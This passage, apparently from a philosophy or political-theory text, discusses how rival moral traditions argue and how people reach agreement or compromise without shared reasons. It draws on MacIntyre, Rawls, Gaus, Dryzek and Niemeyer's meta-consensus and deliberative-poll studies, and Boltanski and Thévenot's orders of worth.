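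It could happen at a bedside too. Suppose the patient's daughter has assumed that the family can keep watch only while the ventilator is running. A nurse asks whether they could sit with him after it is off, and she realises that she had confused keeping watch with keeping the ventilator on. She still believes that his life is sacred, but she has one less reason to continue. The doctor may find that she has partly mistaken her own distress for the patient's. Clearing up such confusions goes some way towards the criterion that Bekkers found missing. But a recruit to a cult may also feel that a confusion has lifted, so the feeling is not enough. People need to be able to say what the confusion was and to check whether their explanation holds up when others question it.

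Taylor calls all these arguments ad hominem, meaning that they start from what a particular opponent accepts or could not reject with a clear head, not that they are personal attacks. Such arguments can have far-reaching effects. Once people can imagine women having the same standing as men, for instance, those who oppose it have to explain why some human beings should have less. If they claim that women are less able, others can test that claim. Taylor thinks that argument put the opponents of change on the defensive and made their position harder and harder to hold, though he does not say that it alone changed the status of women.

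### Nietzsche and Longino on using several perspectives

MacIntyre and Taylor mostly describe one position giving way to another, but a perspectivist may recommend keeping several in use. In the third essay of *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), Friedrich Nietzsche argues that all knowing is from a perspective, and that a person who can bring more perspectives and feelings to a thing will understand it more fully. He calls this ability objectivity. It differs from detachment, because someone who suppressed every interest would have no reason to notice one feature of a situation rather than another.

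Nietzsche's claim gives people a reason to listen to opponents even when they do not expect to change sides. The doctor who has learned to see the bedside as the family do will notice things she would otherwise have missed. But the comparison with eyesight has limits. Views of a statue from different sides fit together because the statue has one shape, whereas moral perspectives can contradict each other. Adding more perspectives may not help if they share a bias, and Nietzsche gives no procedure for combining them.

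MacIntyre thought that Nietzsche's followers undermined themselves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his criticism of Michel Foucault, whose *The Order of Things* (1966) presented the history of ideas as a series of incommensurable schemes, none with a better claim to truth than the others. The book is itself such a scheme, so it is hard to see why anyone should believe it. This is a serious objection to treating all perspectives as equal, but it has less force against the claim that some perspectives are fuller than others, since a perspectivist can say that her own view is a perspective too and invite criticism.

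The American philosopher of science Helen Longino describes how such criticism should work. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) she points out that observations support a hypothesis only with the help of background assumptions. Some anthropologists took chipped stones as evidence that early men hunted, while others took similar stones as evidence that early women gathered and prepared plants. The stones alone favoured neither reading. People seldom notice their own assumptions, but critics who do not share them often can. Longino therefore treats objectivity as something communities have to varying degrees, and in *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002) she gives four conditions for this.

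- Venues. The community must have recognised public places for criticism, and must take criticism about as seriously as original work.
- Uptake. Members must respond to criticism, and over time their beliefs must change because of it. Merely tolerating dissent is not enough.
- Public standards. Critics must be able to appeal to some standards that the community recognises. Those standards are also open to criticism.
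- Tempered equality of intellectual authority. Nobody's view may prevail because of wealth or political power. Equality is "tempered" because people still differ in what they know, and can lose standing if they ignore criticism.

Longino wrote these conditions for science. The third is the hardest to meet between moral frameworks, but it does not require people to share all their standards. The Yavapai and the dam planners, for instance, could both recognise that breaking a promise is usually wrong. Their dispute lacked uptake, because the planners had no way to change their model in response to the complaint about Roosevelt's promise.

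### The charge of relativism

The most common objection to MacIntyre is that he has made all justification relative. The general argument is that every standard belongs to some framework, so people can justify a claim only by the standards of a framework. Since no framework's standards have authority over another's, critics conclude that no framework is better than any other.

MacIntyre accepts the premise that all standards belong to traditions but denies that the conclusion follows. A tradition's adherents can fail by their own standards, and if a rival tradition explains their failure, the two are no longer in the same position. He also rejects the idea that truth is only agreement within a tradition. Lutz explains that MacIntyre follows Aquinas in taking truth to be the conformity of judgements to real things.

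This reply seems compatible with his view that there are no bare facts free of theory. Even if people always describe the world in the terms of their tradition, those descriptions can still reveal problems with its theories. The Aristotelians, for example, described the stone's flight in their own terms, as motion that needed a mover, but could not find the mover.

MacIntyre adds that relativists have no position from which to argue, because people inside a tradition have standards by which some claims are better than others, and people outside every tradition have no standards by which to judge all traditions equal. This argument is too quick, because a relativist can argue from within a modern liberal education. MacIntyre also replies to what he calls the perspectivist challenge, the proposal that rival traditions should stop calling each other false. That proposal is much stronger than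 perspectivism as defined here, and neither Nietzsche's remark about eyes nor Longino's conditions depend on it.

Some relativity remains in MacIntyre's view. He says that people can never claim to possess the final truth, only the best account so far, and that even their idea of what makes an account good may change. Two people with different histories may therefore be justified in believing different things, even if one of them is wrong.

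### Whether the argument is circular

A related complaint is that MacIntyre's own theory faces a dilemma. If he offers it as true for everyone, he seems to be relying on a standard above all traditions, which he says does not exist. If he offers it only as a product of his Thomist tradition, people outside that tradition have no obvious reason to accept it. *In defense of the rationality of traditions* (Seipel, 2015) reports that several commentators have pressed this dilemma, and argues that they are mistaken.

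A theory can start in one tradition and still be useful in others. A Confucian or a liberal can check whether their own school changed in the way MacIntyre describes. If it did, they have a reason of their own to accept his account, whatever they think of Aquinas. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, MacIntyre acknowledged that people who find Thomism irrational will see little reason in his book to adopt it.

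The objection is harder to answer when people do not regard an unsolved problem as a fault. A believer may hold that a contradiction in doctrine is a mystery and that accepting it is a test of faith, in which case MacIntyre's first step never happens. A critic can still use roughly Taylor's method and ask whether she treats contradictions this way in other parts of her life, but she may have a consistent answer.

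### Who decides what counts as a crisis

MacIntyre's theory has another weakness if the stronger party can decide which problems count. *More about MacIntyre* (2006) retells his example of a person living in Ireland in 1700 who belongs to both the native Irish community and that of the English plantation owners. With the Irish, the person calls one town Doire Colmcille, which recalls St Columba and his oak wood. With the English, the person calls it Londonderry, after the London companies that helped to colonise it. Each name implies something about who has a right to the place, and there is no neutral name. The English name came into official use through conquest and settlement, without anyone first showing the Irish a flaw in their own tradition.

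MacIntyre's favourite tradition suffered in a similar way. Lutz recounts that condemnations at Paris and Oxford in 1277 covered a number of Aristotelian teachings, including some by Aquinas, and made his philosophy dangerous. John Duns Scotus, a member of the influential Franciscan order, was among Aquinas's critics. Later generations took their questions from Scotus and William of Ockham. Aquinas's thought returned to the centre of Catholic teaching only after Pope Leo XIII called for its revival in 1879. So on MacIntyre's own account, politics did much to displace the better tradition, and a pope's authority helped to restore it.

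MacIntyre can reply that he never predicted that better traditions would win. Whether people can solve their own problems is a matter of fact that officials cannot change by decree. But officials can keep a problem off the agenda, and the people inside a tradition may then not know that it is in trouble. Where Longino's conditions are not met, because critics have no venue or the powerful never respond to them, the fact that nobody admits to a crisis is weak evidence that the framework is sound. Similarly, when a weaker group says that its own tradition has failed, one should ask what would have happened to its members if they had said otherwise.

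### Traditions that never meet a crisis, and Wong's limits

Two traditions may both meet their own standards. MacIntyre thought people seldom come to see a whole tradition as refuted. He wrote about Confucians and Aristotelians as adherents of rival accounts of the virtues. Neither the Confucian idea of *li*, or ritual propriety, nor the Aristotelian idea of a city-state's common life has a close counterpart in the other tradition. Both traditions have lasted for more than two thousand years and have recovered from many difficulties. MacIntyre's account gives their adherents no reason to change sides unless one tradition fails by its own standards.

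Taylor also allows for disputes that reason cannot settle. He discusses communities in which family honour can require killing a female relative. If their members notice that other peoples define honour differently, and that honour has to fit with their other religious or moral duties, they can begin to ask what true honour is. But he admits that it may be virtually impossible to argue someone into that first step. He thinks people should try arguments case by case, because nothing guarantees in advance that relativism is false.

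The philosopher David Wong is less troubled by this possibility. In *Natural Moralities* (2006) he defends pluralistic relativism, the view that several moralities can be justified, though not every morality is. He thinks that people developed moralities to make cooperation possible and to guide individuals towards worthwhile lives, and that human nature and circumstances limit what can serve those purposes. Because people are partly selfish, for example, a workable morality needs some norm of returning help. Wong also holds that a morality's justification to the people who live under it must not depend on falsehoods. A code that gives women lower status because they supposedly reason badly fails this test.

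Within these limits, Wong thinks that one society may reasonably prioritise individual rights and another the shared life of a community. A person who comes to appreciate the other arrangement may feel what he calls moral ambivalence, where she keeps her own values but no longer feels that they are uniquely right. Since serious disagreement also occurs within every society, he argues that an adequate morality must include the value of accommodation, which is a willingness to stay on constructive terms with people whose moral views conflict with one's own.

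Wong's account is a form of relativism, since he thinks that the truth of some moral claims depends on the morality in question, but it leaves plenty of room to criticise moralities. Its weak point is its claim about what morality is for. A believer who thinks that morality exists to honour God, and that cooperation is at most a welcome result, will not accept Wong's test as neutral. She may still agree with him about particular cases, because her own tradition probably condemns deceiving people about why they must obey.

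## Agreeing on what to do without agreeing on why

People often agree on an act or a rule while disagreeing about what makes it right. Suppose the dying patient's brother cannot reach the hospital until Friday. The family want to keep the ventilator running until then because they believe nobody should abandon the dying. The doctor thinks that, with more sedation, a few extra days will cause the patient little distress. They agree to keep it running until Friday, though neither has accepted the other's view of what is sacred or cruel.

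Political theorists have described several kinds of agreement like this one. They differ mainly in how much the parties share beyond the decision itself.

### Agreement on cases

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls the hospital kind of agreement "incompletely theorised". *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes how participants in a legal dispute agree on a result and on fairly narrow reasons for it, but need not agree on fundamental principles. When they disagree about an abstraction, they turn to something more particular. The doctor and the family agree to wait and share one such reason, that a brother should be able to say goodbye, but they leave all deeper questions unsettled.

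In his Tanner lectures, *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein (1996) suggests that agreement on actions without agreement on reasons matters in democratic discussion as well as in law. He begins with John Stuart Mill's remark that people with different ultimate standards often agree about secondary ends.

People can also agree on an abstraction and leave the particulars open. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, Sunstein (2007) points out that people who disagree about a great deal can still write "freedom of speech" or "equality under the law" into a constitution. Delegates who disagree about whether free speech covers blasphemy can all vote for the clause, but they or their successors will have to argue about blasphemy later.

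The best-known report of agreement on cases comes from medical ethics. In 1974 the US Congress created a National Commission to propose rules for research on human beings. Two years earlier, the press had revealed that government doctors in Tuskegee, Alabama, had left hundreds of Black men untreated for syphilis to study the disease. The Commission's eleven members included scientists, lawyers and ethicists, and held a variety of religious and secular views. Albert Jonsen was a member, and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin worked with the staff.

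In *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), Jonsen and Toulmin report that members of the US National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects usually agreed about which kinds of research to allow, but gave different and sometimes conflicting reasons when they appealed to principles. They reached agreement by comparing hard cases with clear ones. In research on children, for example, a harder case might be taking a little extra blood from a healthy child. One can ask whether this is more like a trial of a drug that will probably help the child or a dangerous experiment that cannot. Jonsen and Toulmin concluded that the members were surer of their judgements about cases than of any principle, and used this to defend casuistry, the old practice of reasoning from typical cases.

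The Commission did agree on some principles, however. Its 1979 Belmont Report names respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Tom Beauchamp, the philosopher who drafted much of it, recalled that the members moved back and forth between principles and cases. They did not agree on every case either. David Louisell, a law professor, dissented from part of the report on fetal research, a subject to which the members' views on abortion were relevant.

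MacIntyre also noticed that ethicists who disagree about fundamentals often agree about practical questions. Dryzek and Niemeyer, in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, reply that he mainly had Western ethicists in mind, whose differences are small compared with those found elsewhere in the world. The differences among the Commission's members were probably relatively small too. They were educated Americans who spent about four years on a common task, so their success is only modest evidence about groups who distrust each other.

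### Rawls and public reason

John Rawls wanted a more stable agreement, on the basic institutions of a whole society. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he calls a religion or philosophy that covers most of life a "comprehensive doctrine". He thinks a free society will always contain several reasonable doctrines, so its citizens cannot base their constitution on any one of them. They need a political conception of justice, meaning a set of principles for their main institutions that they can state without relying on a particular religion or philosophy.

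Citizens reach an overlapping consensus when adherents of each doctrine support this conception for their own moral reasons. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, whom Dryzek and Niemeyer quote, gives religious toleration as an example. Some Christians support it because they think each person answers to God for his own beliefs. Secular followers of John Locke support it because they think force cannot change beliefs. Kantians appeal to autonomy, and followers of Mill appeal to individuality and the free exchange of ideas.

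Rawls's citizens share more than Sunstein's judges do, because they agree on both the principles of justice and the ideas behind them, such as the idea of citizens as free and equal. This gives them a common stock of arguments, which Rawls calls public reason. When constitutional essentials or basic justice are at stake, officials and voters should be able to defend their positions with political values that other citizens could reasonably accept. Rawls later added that people may bring religious arguments into public debate if they offer proper political reasons in due course. A legislator may say she supports racial equality because God made everyone in his image, but she should also be ready to argue from equal citizenship.

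### Gaus on convergence

Religious critics complained that public reason requires believers to argue in other people's terms. The philosopher Gerald Gaus thought justification did not require shared reasons. In *The Order of Public Reason* (2011), he holds that a moral rule is justified to a group if each member, judging by her own values after a fair amount of reflection, has sufficient reason to accept it rather than have no common rule on the matter. This is usually called the convergence view, because people accept the same rule for different reasons.

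Suppose three groups of villagers share a river that runs low in summer. They consider taking turns, dividing the water by farm size, or supplying the temple's land first.

| Group | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Large farmers | farm size, turns, no rule, temple first |
| Smallholders | turns, farm size, no rule, temple first |
| Temple members | temple first, turns, farm size, no rule |

Two groups would rather have no rule than supply the temple first, so that proposal fails. Everyone prefers each of the other two rules to having none, and Gaus calls such rules eligible. The temple members might accept taking turns because their scripture tells them to share water, and the smallholders because they want to save their crops. Both groups have sufficient reason to follow the same rule, though neither has to find the other's reason convincing.

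Gaus thinks people can settle on one eligible rule as it spreads, because each person gains by following the rule their neighbours already follow. He does not offer a formula for choosing between turns and farm size.

Gaus's test gives a good deal of power to people who are content without a rule. If the large farmers have deep wells and can manage without an agreement, they can reject any rule that would reduce their water supply. Gaus accepted that his approach favours limited government, which critics on the left see as a reason to doubt it. They ask why proposed rules should be compared with having no rule, since that may suit the strong.

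### Three kinds of meta-consensus

The political theorists John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer observe that a person's preference about a policy depends on their values and on their beliefs about what the policy will do. People who disagree about any of these can still reach a meta-consensus, in which they agree on which values, beliefs or options are legitimate without agreeing on how to rank them.

| Kind of meta-consensus | What people agree on | What they may still dispute |
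|---|---|---|
| Normative | Each side's values are legitimate | Which value should take priority |
| Epistemic | The disputed beliefs are credible and relevant | Which beliefs are true |
| Preference | Which options are acceptable, or what the choice is mainly about | Which option is best |

Epistemic meta-consensus is useful when the evidence is poor. Dryzek and Niemeyer mention people who live near toxic waste and report illnesses that epidemiological studies do not confirm. If officials and residents stop ridiculing each other's methods, they may agree on a precautionary policy without settling who is right.

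Normative meta-consensus may already be quite common. Psychologists have found that most people accept much the same basic values in the abstract but prioritize them differently. Partisans can hide this agreement by treating their opponents' values as illegitimate. Dryzek and Niemeyer give the example of James Watt, the Interior Secretary who cancelled the Orme Dam and once distinguished between environmentalists and Americans.

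A harder case comes from Colorado in the 1990s, where 60 to 70 people met to advise the state on HIV and AIDS. They included gay activists, people with AIDS and fundamentalist Christians who campaigned against gay rights. In 1992 the state's voters had barred state and local governments from explicitly protecting the civil rights of gay people. One activist refused to go on until the group treated AIDS as a matter of public health instead of morality, but the Christians saw it as entirely a moral issue. Everyone wanted fewer people to suffer and die, but this did not end the deadlock.

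After many meetings with a mediator, both sides realised that they would not change each other's values. They agreed in writing that prevention methods should suit the range of moral views in a community. The resulting plan included moral education in schools, which the activists still disliked, and sexually explicit material for gay men, which the Christians still disliked. The mediator suggested that everyone go home when a discussion about whether being gay was a choice was close to getting out of hand.

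Dryzek and Niemeyer distinguish this from an overlapping consensus, because neither side found the other's measures acceptable by its own doctrine. Each side only recognised that public policy should give some weight to the other's values. They note that the Christians could do this without accepting gay identity as legitimate. The case suggests that people can agree on a policy with little mutual approval, but this is a single case, and the participants had volunteered to keep meeting.

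### How a shared view of the issue can prevent a voting cycle

Preference meta-consensus can affect the result even when people go on to vote. Suppose three equal groups must choose between a big dam (B), small works that would flood a little land (S) and no construction (N). The city ranks them B-S-N, the farmers S-N-B and the valley residents N-B-S. The residents want no construction, but if they must lose land, they would at least like full flood protection.

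| Vote | City | Farmers | Valley residents | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B against S | B | S | B | B |
| S against N | S | S | N | S |
| N against B | B | N | N | N |

One majority prefers B to S, another prefers S to N, and yet another prefers N to B. This cycle is known as Condorcet's paradox, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician. Whatever the groups choose, two of the three would rather have something else. The chair can determine the outcome by choosing the order of votes. If the groups vote on B and S first, B wins and then loses to N. If they start with S and N, B wins in the end, and if they start with N and B, S wins.

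Now suppose that, after discussion, all three groups come to see the issue as a question of how much land each plan would flood. The valley residents change their ranking to N-S-B, and the others keep theirs. The farmers and the residents now prefer S to B, and the city and the farmers prefer S to N, so S beats both alternatives, although the groups still have three different first choices.

The new rankings are single-peaked. With the options on a line in order of land flooded (N, S, B), a person's ranking is single-peaked if she has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they lie from it in either direction. The residents' old ranking was not single-peaked on this line, because they ranked S below B even though S is closer to N, their favourite. A group's rankings are single-peaked if everyone's ranking is single-peaked on the same line.

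The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that if an odd number of voters have single-peaked rankings, the median voter's favourite beats every other option in a two-way vote, which makes it a Condorcet winner. With three options, rankings are single-peaked when the middle option on the line is nobody's last choice. Each option was originally some group's last choice, so no ordering of the options would have made the rankings single-peaked. After the discussion, nobody ranks S last, so a line with S in the middle works.

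### Testing the idea in Deliberative Polls

In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) tested whether discussion has this effect, using data from nine Deliberative Polls covering thirteen issues. In a Deliberative Poll, researchers interview a random sample of the public and invite its members to spend a weekend discussing an issue. The participants receive balanced briefing papers, talk in small groups with trained moderators and question competing experts. At the end they answer the interview questions again.

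Large groups are almost never perfectly single-peaked, so List and colleagues measured how close they came. They found the line on which the most people's rankings were single-peaked, then divided the number of those people, *m*, by the sample size, *n*. The score *m/n* is 1 if everyone's ranking is single-peaked on the same line. Some rankings will fit the best line by chance, so the score also has a minimum. If nobody is indifferent between options, the minimum is 2/3 for three options, 1/3 for four and 2/15 for five.

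| Issues | Number | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Little public attention | 7 | +0.141 |
| Moderate attention | 3 | +0.116 |
| High attention | 3 | −0.006 |
| All | 13 | +0.101 |

The score rose most in New Haven, Connecticut, from 0.515 to 0.803. Participants there discussed how far neighbouring towns should share property-tax revenue. The options had a natural order, from full local control to compulsory sharing.

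Participants did not generally come to agree more on their first choices. An index of that agreement rose for only four issues and fell slightly on average. Learning seems to have mattered. On the ten issues with a usable knowledge test, the score rose by an average of 0.147 among people who did well on the final test and by 0.052 among the rest. In New Haven the researchers also varied the order of the two topics, and most or all of the rise on revenue sharing came while participants were discussing it, so the briefing papers or the passage of time are less likely to explain the rise.

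The three issues that had already received a lot of attention were the British monarchy, an Australian referendum on becoming a republic, and New Haven's airport. List and colleagues suggest that earlier public debate had already organised people's preferences on them. That may be only part of the explanation, because the average starting score was 0.751, close to the minimum of two thirds for three options, which left plenty of room for a rise. People may also be less willing to adopt a common view of an issue once they have taken sides.

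Nine of the thirteen issues came from polls about electricity in Texas, where participants weighed things like cost, pollution and reliable supply. The results are good evidence that discussion can help people organise an unfamiliar policy question, but much weaker evidence about conflicts like the one in Colorado.

### The Bloomfield Track jury

A smaller study in Australia followed people's reasons as well as their rankings. The Bloomfield Track is a rough road through World Heritage rainforest in far north Queensland. In 2000, a jury of twelve citizens spent four days considering its future. They could recommend sealing it with bitumen, upgrading it with gravel, stabilising its steep slopes, leaving it alone or closing it.

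*The Ends of Deliberation* (Niemeyer and Dryzek, 2007) reports each juror's ranking of the five options before and after the discussion. The jurors also sorted 42 statements about the road by how strongly they agreed with them. At the start, two jurors ranked closure first and seven ranked it last. By the end, seven ranked it first and nobody ranked it last. Closure could now beat any other option in a two-way vote, whereas stabilising the slopes had been the strongest option before the discussion.

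The jurors' rankings became only slightly more single-peaked. With the options ordered from most to least vehicle access, nine rankings were single-peaked beforehand and ten afterwards, so the score rose from 0.75 to 0.83. Niemeyer and Dryzek think it mattered more that the jurors came to see the main choice as whether to close the road or keep it in some form.

Their reasons had changed too. Before the discussion, most jurors believed that soil washing off the road was damaging coral reefs, and that the road gave a remote community important access. Both claims lost support. The jurors learned that the community had another route inland, and they became more worried that the road would bring development into the rainforest. None of them had rejected environmental or community interests at the start, but many had assumed that any gain for the environment would be a loss for the community,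 and this now seemed less obvious.

Niemeyer and Dryzek then compared every pair of jurors to see whether those with similar reasons also had similar rankings. The correlation was −0.12 before the discussion and 0.75 afterwards. They call this consistency between reasons and preferences inter-subjective rationality and regard it as a sign of good deliberation.

These figures are striking, but the jury had only twelve people and there was no control jury. It is also unclear how far the case supports agreement without shared reasons. At the start, some jurors favoured upgrading the road because they thought development benefited both people and nature. Others put the environment first and hoped gravel would reduce the erosion. Their agreement on upgrading ended once the jurors stopped believing the reef was in danger.

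### Whether the agreement is only a truce

Rawls worried that people might keep an agreement only while it suited them. He called such an arrangement a modus vivendi and gave the example of Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. Both believed that rulers should uphold the true religion, so each side would tolerate the other only until it was strong enough to impose its own faith. An overlapping consensus should last longer, because each group has moral reasons to keep supporting it even if the group gains power.

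Agreements of Sunstein's kind lack this assurance. People often enter mediation because they fear what will happen otherwise. Dryzek and Niemeyer describe environmentalists who accept "responsible development" because they expect irresponsible development without a deal. Practising mediators reply that, in their experience, negotiated agreements do last, but that they take hard work and require each side to recognise the other's concerns as legitimate. The agreements that last may therefore be those in which the parties share more than the result.

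One way to tell the difference is to ask what each side would do if it could win outright. If the family could compel the hospital to continue indefinitely, would they still agree to review the decision on Friday? If not, the agreement is a truce, though it may still be worth having, since the brother gets to say goodbye either way.

In *Democratic Consensus as an Essential Byproduct*, Fuerstein (2014) argues that people who deliberate should aim at well-supported views and treat consensus, including meta-consensus, as a by-product. He distinguishes the value of agreeing at all from the merits of what people agree on. Drivers benefit from keeping to the same side of the road, whichever side it is. Scientists' agreement, by contrast, is valuable because it usually results from attention to the evidence, and it would lose that value if they had adjusted their claims in order to agree. Fuerstein's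 argument is strong for questions that have a best answer, such as whether the reef is in danger. But where two plans are on a par, there may be nothing better to find, and the benefits of agreeing become a good reason to choose one.

### When a new case arises

If the brother's flight is cancelled and he cannot come for another two weeks, the family still has the same reason to wait, but the doctor does not, because she accepted only a few days of mild distress. The hospital agreement doesn't settle what to do next because they agreed only about Friday.

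Rawls's consensus has the same weakness on a larger scale. Waldron thinks that Christians, Kantians and followers of Mill arrive at slightly different versions of toleration, which support different actions in the very disputes that a principle of toleration ought to settle. Someone who values toleration because force cannot change beliefs has no obvious objection to a government that discourages a religion by subtler means, whereas someone who values autonomy does.

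*Validity and scope as criteria for deliberative epistemic quality across pluralism* (Knops, 2017) recommends keeping track of an agreement's scope, meaning the unquestioned assumptions that limit the reasoning behind it. People who know those limits are less likely to apply the agreement where it doesn't hold, and they can see where to resume the discussion. The doctor and the family could write down that they are waiting for the brother and expect him by Friday. This would not settle the new case, but neither side could fairly accuse the other of breaking its word.

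### Who is left out

Any list of legitimate values excludes somebody's values. Rawls counts people as reasonable only if they already accept fair cooperation among free and equal citizens, and critics such as the political theorist Chantal Mouffe object that the agreement then includes few non-liberals. Meta-consensus is more flexible, but Dryzek and Niemeyer admit that it always excludes some positions. They would exclude Nazi values, "crackpot science", and scientific claims that only partisans have funded or produced. Their distinction between people who start from evidence and people who start from an interest is sensible in principle, but in a real dispute each side is likely to count itself among those who start from evidence.

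A shared view of what the issue is about can exclude people less visibly. In *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, Ottonelli and Porello (2012) argue that such agreement demands much more than its supporters think and is hostile to pluralism. In *Democracy as Intellectual Taste?*, Dufek (2018) summarises their conditions, which require people to agree on which values lie at the two ends of the line and on what each option would bring about, and then to rank the options accordingly. Dufek concludes that a group can have more meta-consensus or more diversity, but not both.

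Suppose the valley residents ranked the options N-B-S because the government had promised never to flood their land. Any flooding would break that promise, so if it was going to be broken, they wanted full flood protection in return. Their ranking made sense. Measuring the issue by the area flooded removes the voting cycle, but it also removes the promise from the discussion, much as the planners' model did at Orme. If the residents adopt the new measure because they find it convincing, that is fair to them. But if the chair imposes it, S wins because the chair has left out their reason. Dryzek and Niemeyer similarly say that participants should discover the dimension for themselves.

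Even a dimension that voters adopt freely may come from a campaign. Under the model proposed for an Australian republic, parliament would appoint the president. Before the poll on the republic, monarchists and supporters of a directly elected president had together attacked this model as a "politicians' republic". Dryzek and Niemeyer think this explains why voters at first arranged the options from elitist to non-elitist. After the weekend's discussion, the main dimension ran from republican to monarchist.

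People fighting an injustice may also have good reason to refuse a meta-consensus. Civil rights campaigners in the United States would have weakened their case by accepting white supremacy as one legitimate value among others. Martin Luther King instead appealed to the Declaration of Independence and the Bill of Rights, which many white Southerners already honoured, so he could argue from some of their values without accepting all of them.

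## Compromise and case-by-case balancing in organisations and clinics

Abraham wants to buy a piece of land from Ephron as a burial place for his wife. He offers 300 pieces of silver and Ephron asks for 400. Neither thinks the other's price unreasonable, so they can settle on 350. Boot (2020), in *Compromise Between Incommensurable Ethical Values*, adapts this biblical example from the philosopher Avishai Margalit, who thinks that people who recognise each other's claims should meet somewhere near the middle. (In Genesis itself, Abraham pays the full 400.)

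Abraham and Ephron can meet halfway because they disagree about an amount of silver. Suppose instead that some residents of a town want to build 200 houses on a wetland and others want none. The mayor proposes 100. The access road for even a few houses would drain most of the marsh, so the conservationists would lose nearly everything they care about, while the housing campaigners would get half of what they asked for. The proposal is a midpoint only in the number of houses, which is how the campaigners measure the outcome. A midpoint between the two values would need a scale that measured both homes and marshland. If the town has no such scale, a compromise has to mean something other than meeting halfway.

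### Compromise without a midpoint

Boot argues that no midpoint exists between incommensurable values. He uses the small-improvement argument, as in the case of Raz's lawyer and clarinettist. He compares a policy that distributes income very equally with a series of less equal policies that produce more total welfare. The equal policy is better than those that produce only slightly more welfare and worse than those that produce vastly more. Across a wide range in between, neither the equal policy nor the less equal one is better, and even a significant gain in welfare does not change that, so no gain exactly makes up for the loss of fairness.

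Boot concludes that any compromise between such values is partly arbitrary. Reasonable people will give the values very different weights, and those who lose can say that nothing outweighed their claim. But his argument still leaves good reasons to reject the extreme options. The town can refuse to drain the whole marsh for two houses even if nobody can say how many houses would justify draining it. Someone who agrees with Broome that the zone is merely vague faces much the same choice within it.

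A balance is not always better than an extreme, either. One of Boot's examples is Paul Gauguin, who gave up a career in banking and left his family to paint. A Gauguin who painted only at weekends might have achieved little as an artist and still neglected his children.

People can nevertheless compromise through a mixed arrangement, in which each side gets part of what it wanted and puts up with part of what the other wanted. The town might put 60 houses on the dry edge of the site and protect the rest. The Colorado plan on AIDS was also a mixed arrangement, as it included both moral education and explicit material. In a substitution, both sides drop their own proposals for a third, such as flats on the site of a disused bus depot.

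They can also make concessions on different issues. Suppose the town must also decide whether to allow a tower of flats by the station. The tower would provide more homes than building on the marsh would. The conservationists dislike it, but they care more about the marsh.

| Package | Housing campaigners' ranking | Conservationists' ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Build on the marsh, allow the tower | 1st | 4th |
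| Protect the marsh, allow the tower | 2nd | 2nd |
| Build on the marsh, refuse the tower | 3rd | 3rd |
| Protect the marsh, refuse the tower | 4th | 1st |

Both sides would rather protect the marsh and allow the tower than do the reverse. They can discover this by comparing their rankings, without deciding how many homes a marsh is worth. But the rankings do not show that this package is better than either side's favourite, and the two sides will accept it only if they both prefer it to the outcome without a deal. If the town builds nothing unless everyone agrees, the conservationists already have their first choice and no reason to bargain. Some people also find certain trades insulting, and in experiments on sacred values, offers of money have sometimes hardened participants' opposition.

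A rule can sometimes combine two values without weighing them. Boot discusses John Rawls's difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they bring the greatest benefit to the worst-off group. The numbers below are incomes under three imaginary policies.

| Policy | Worst-off group | Middle group | Best-off group | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most equal | 200 | 400 | 600 | 400 |
| Difference principle | 300 | 700 | 1,100 | 700 |
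| Highest total welfare | 100 | 800 | 1,500 | 800 |

Anyone who follows the principle will choose the second policy, because the worst-off group gets 300 under it and less under the others. That policy also has a higher mean income than the most equal one and a smaller gap between rich and poor than the third. Choosing this way doesn't require deciding how much fairness a unit of welfare is worth. But the philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that the principle is itself a compromise, because it permits large inequalities that nobody deserves. Its followers would have to prefer a society with incomes of 200, 2,000 and 10,000 to one with incomes of 100, 150 and 200. People who find the first society unjust will still have to weigh fairness against welfare.

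### Orders of worth

People who bargain in public usually have to justify what they ask for. In *On Justification*, first published in French in 1991, the sociologists Luc Boltanski and Laurent Thévenot found that people in a dispute do this by appealing to a small number of "orders of worth". Each order combines an idea of the common good with accepted tests of whether a person or thing lives up to it. *When Orders of Worth Clash* (Reinecke, van Bommel and Spicer, 2017) uses this scheme to explain how organisations win moral approval from audiences who judge them by different standards.

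| Order | What people value in it | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Inspired | Creativity and insight | Whether a work strikes people as original |
| Domestic | Kinship, tradition and the authority of elders | Whether people who have long known someone will vouch for them |
| Fame | Reputation | Whether the public recognises a name |
| Civic | The general will | Whether a proposal wins a free vote |
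| Market | Successful competition | Whether buyers will pay the price |
| Industrial | Efficiency and rational organisation | Whether a method works reliably in a trial |

Later researchers added a "green" order, based on care for the environment, and a "projective" order, based on connections and flexibility. All the orders assume a common humanity, so nobody can use them to justify slavery.

A test counts only within its own order. A student cannot pass an exam by paying the examiner, and a high price does not prove that a medicine works. The orders have no common scale, but they mostly share a vocabulary, since people who grow up in a society that uses all six learn to switch between them. The scheme is less helpful in a conflict like the one over the Orme Dam, because what the Yavapai said about the land would fit the domestic order only roughly.

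On Boltanski and Thévenot's account, people compromise when they suspend a clash between two orders without settling it by a test that belongs to only one of them. They create something both sides can value and leave open whose reason is decisive. Fairtrade labelling, for example, uses the market to improve poor producers' livelihoods, which is a civic and domestic aim.

Suppose a health authority wants to close a small maternity ward. Managers make an industrial argument, that a bigger hospital would use its staff more efficiently, and local families reply with a domestic one, that the ward's midwives have delivered three generations of their children. They might agree to keep a midwife-led unit for low-risk births and send other women to the city. The managers can defend the unit as safe, and the families as theirs. But the agreement is fragile. If a new director asks only what each birth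 costs, she is applying a single order's test, and the dispute starts again.

### Three kinds of truce

Reinecke and colleagues treat compromise as one of three truces that organisations can reach with their audiences. They illustrate the truces with other researchers' case studies, so their model is a useful classification that still needs testing.

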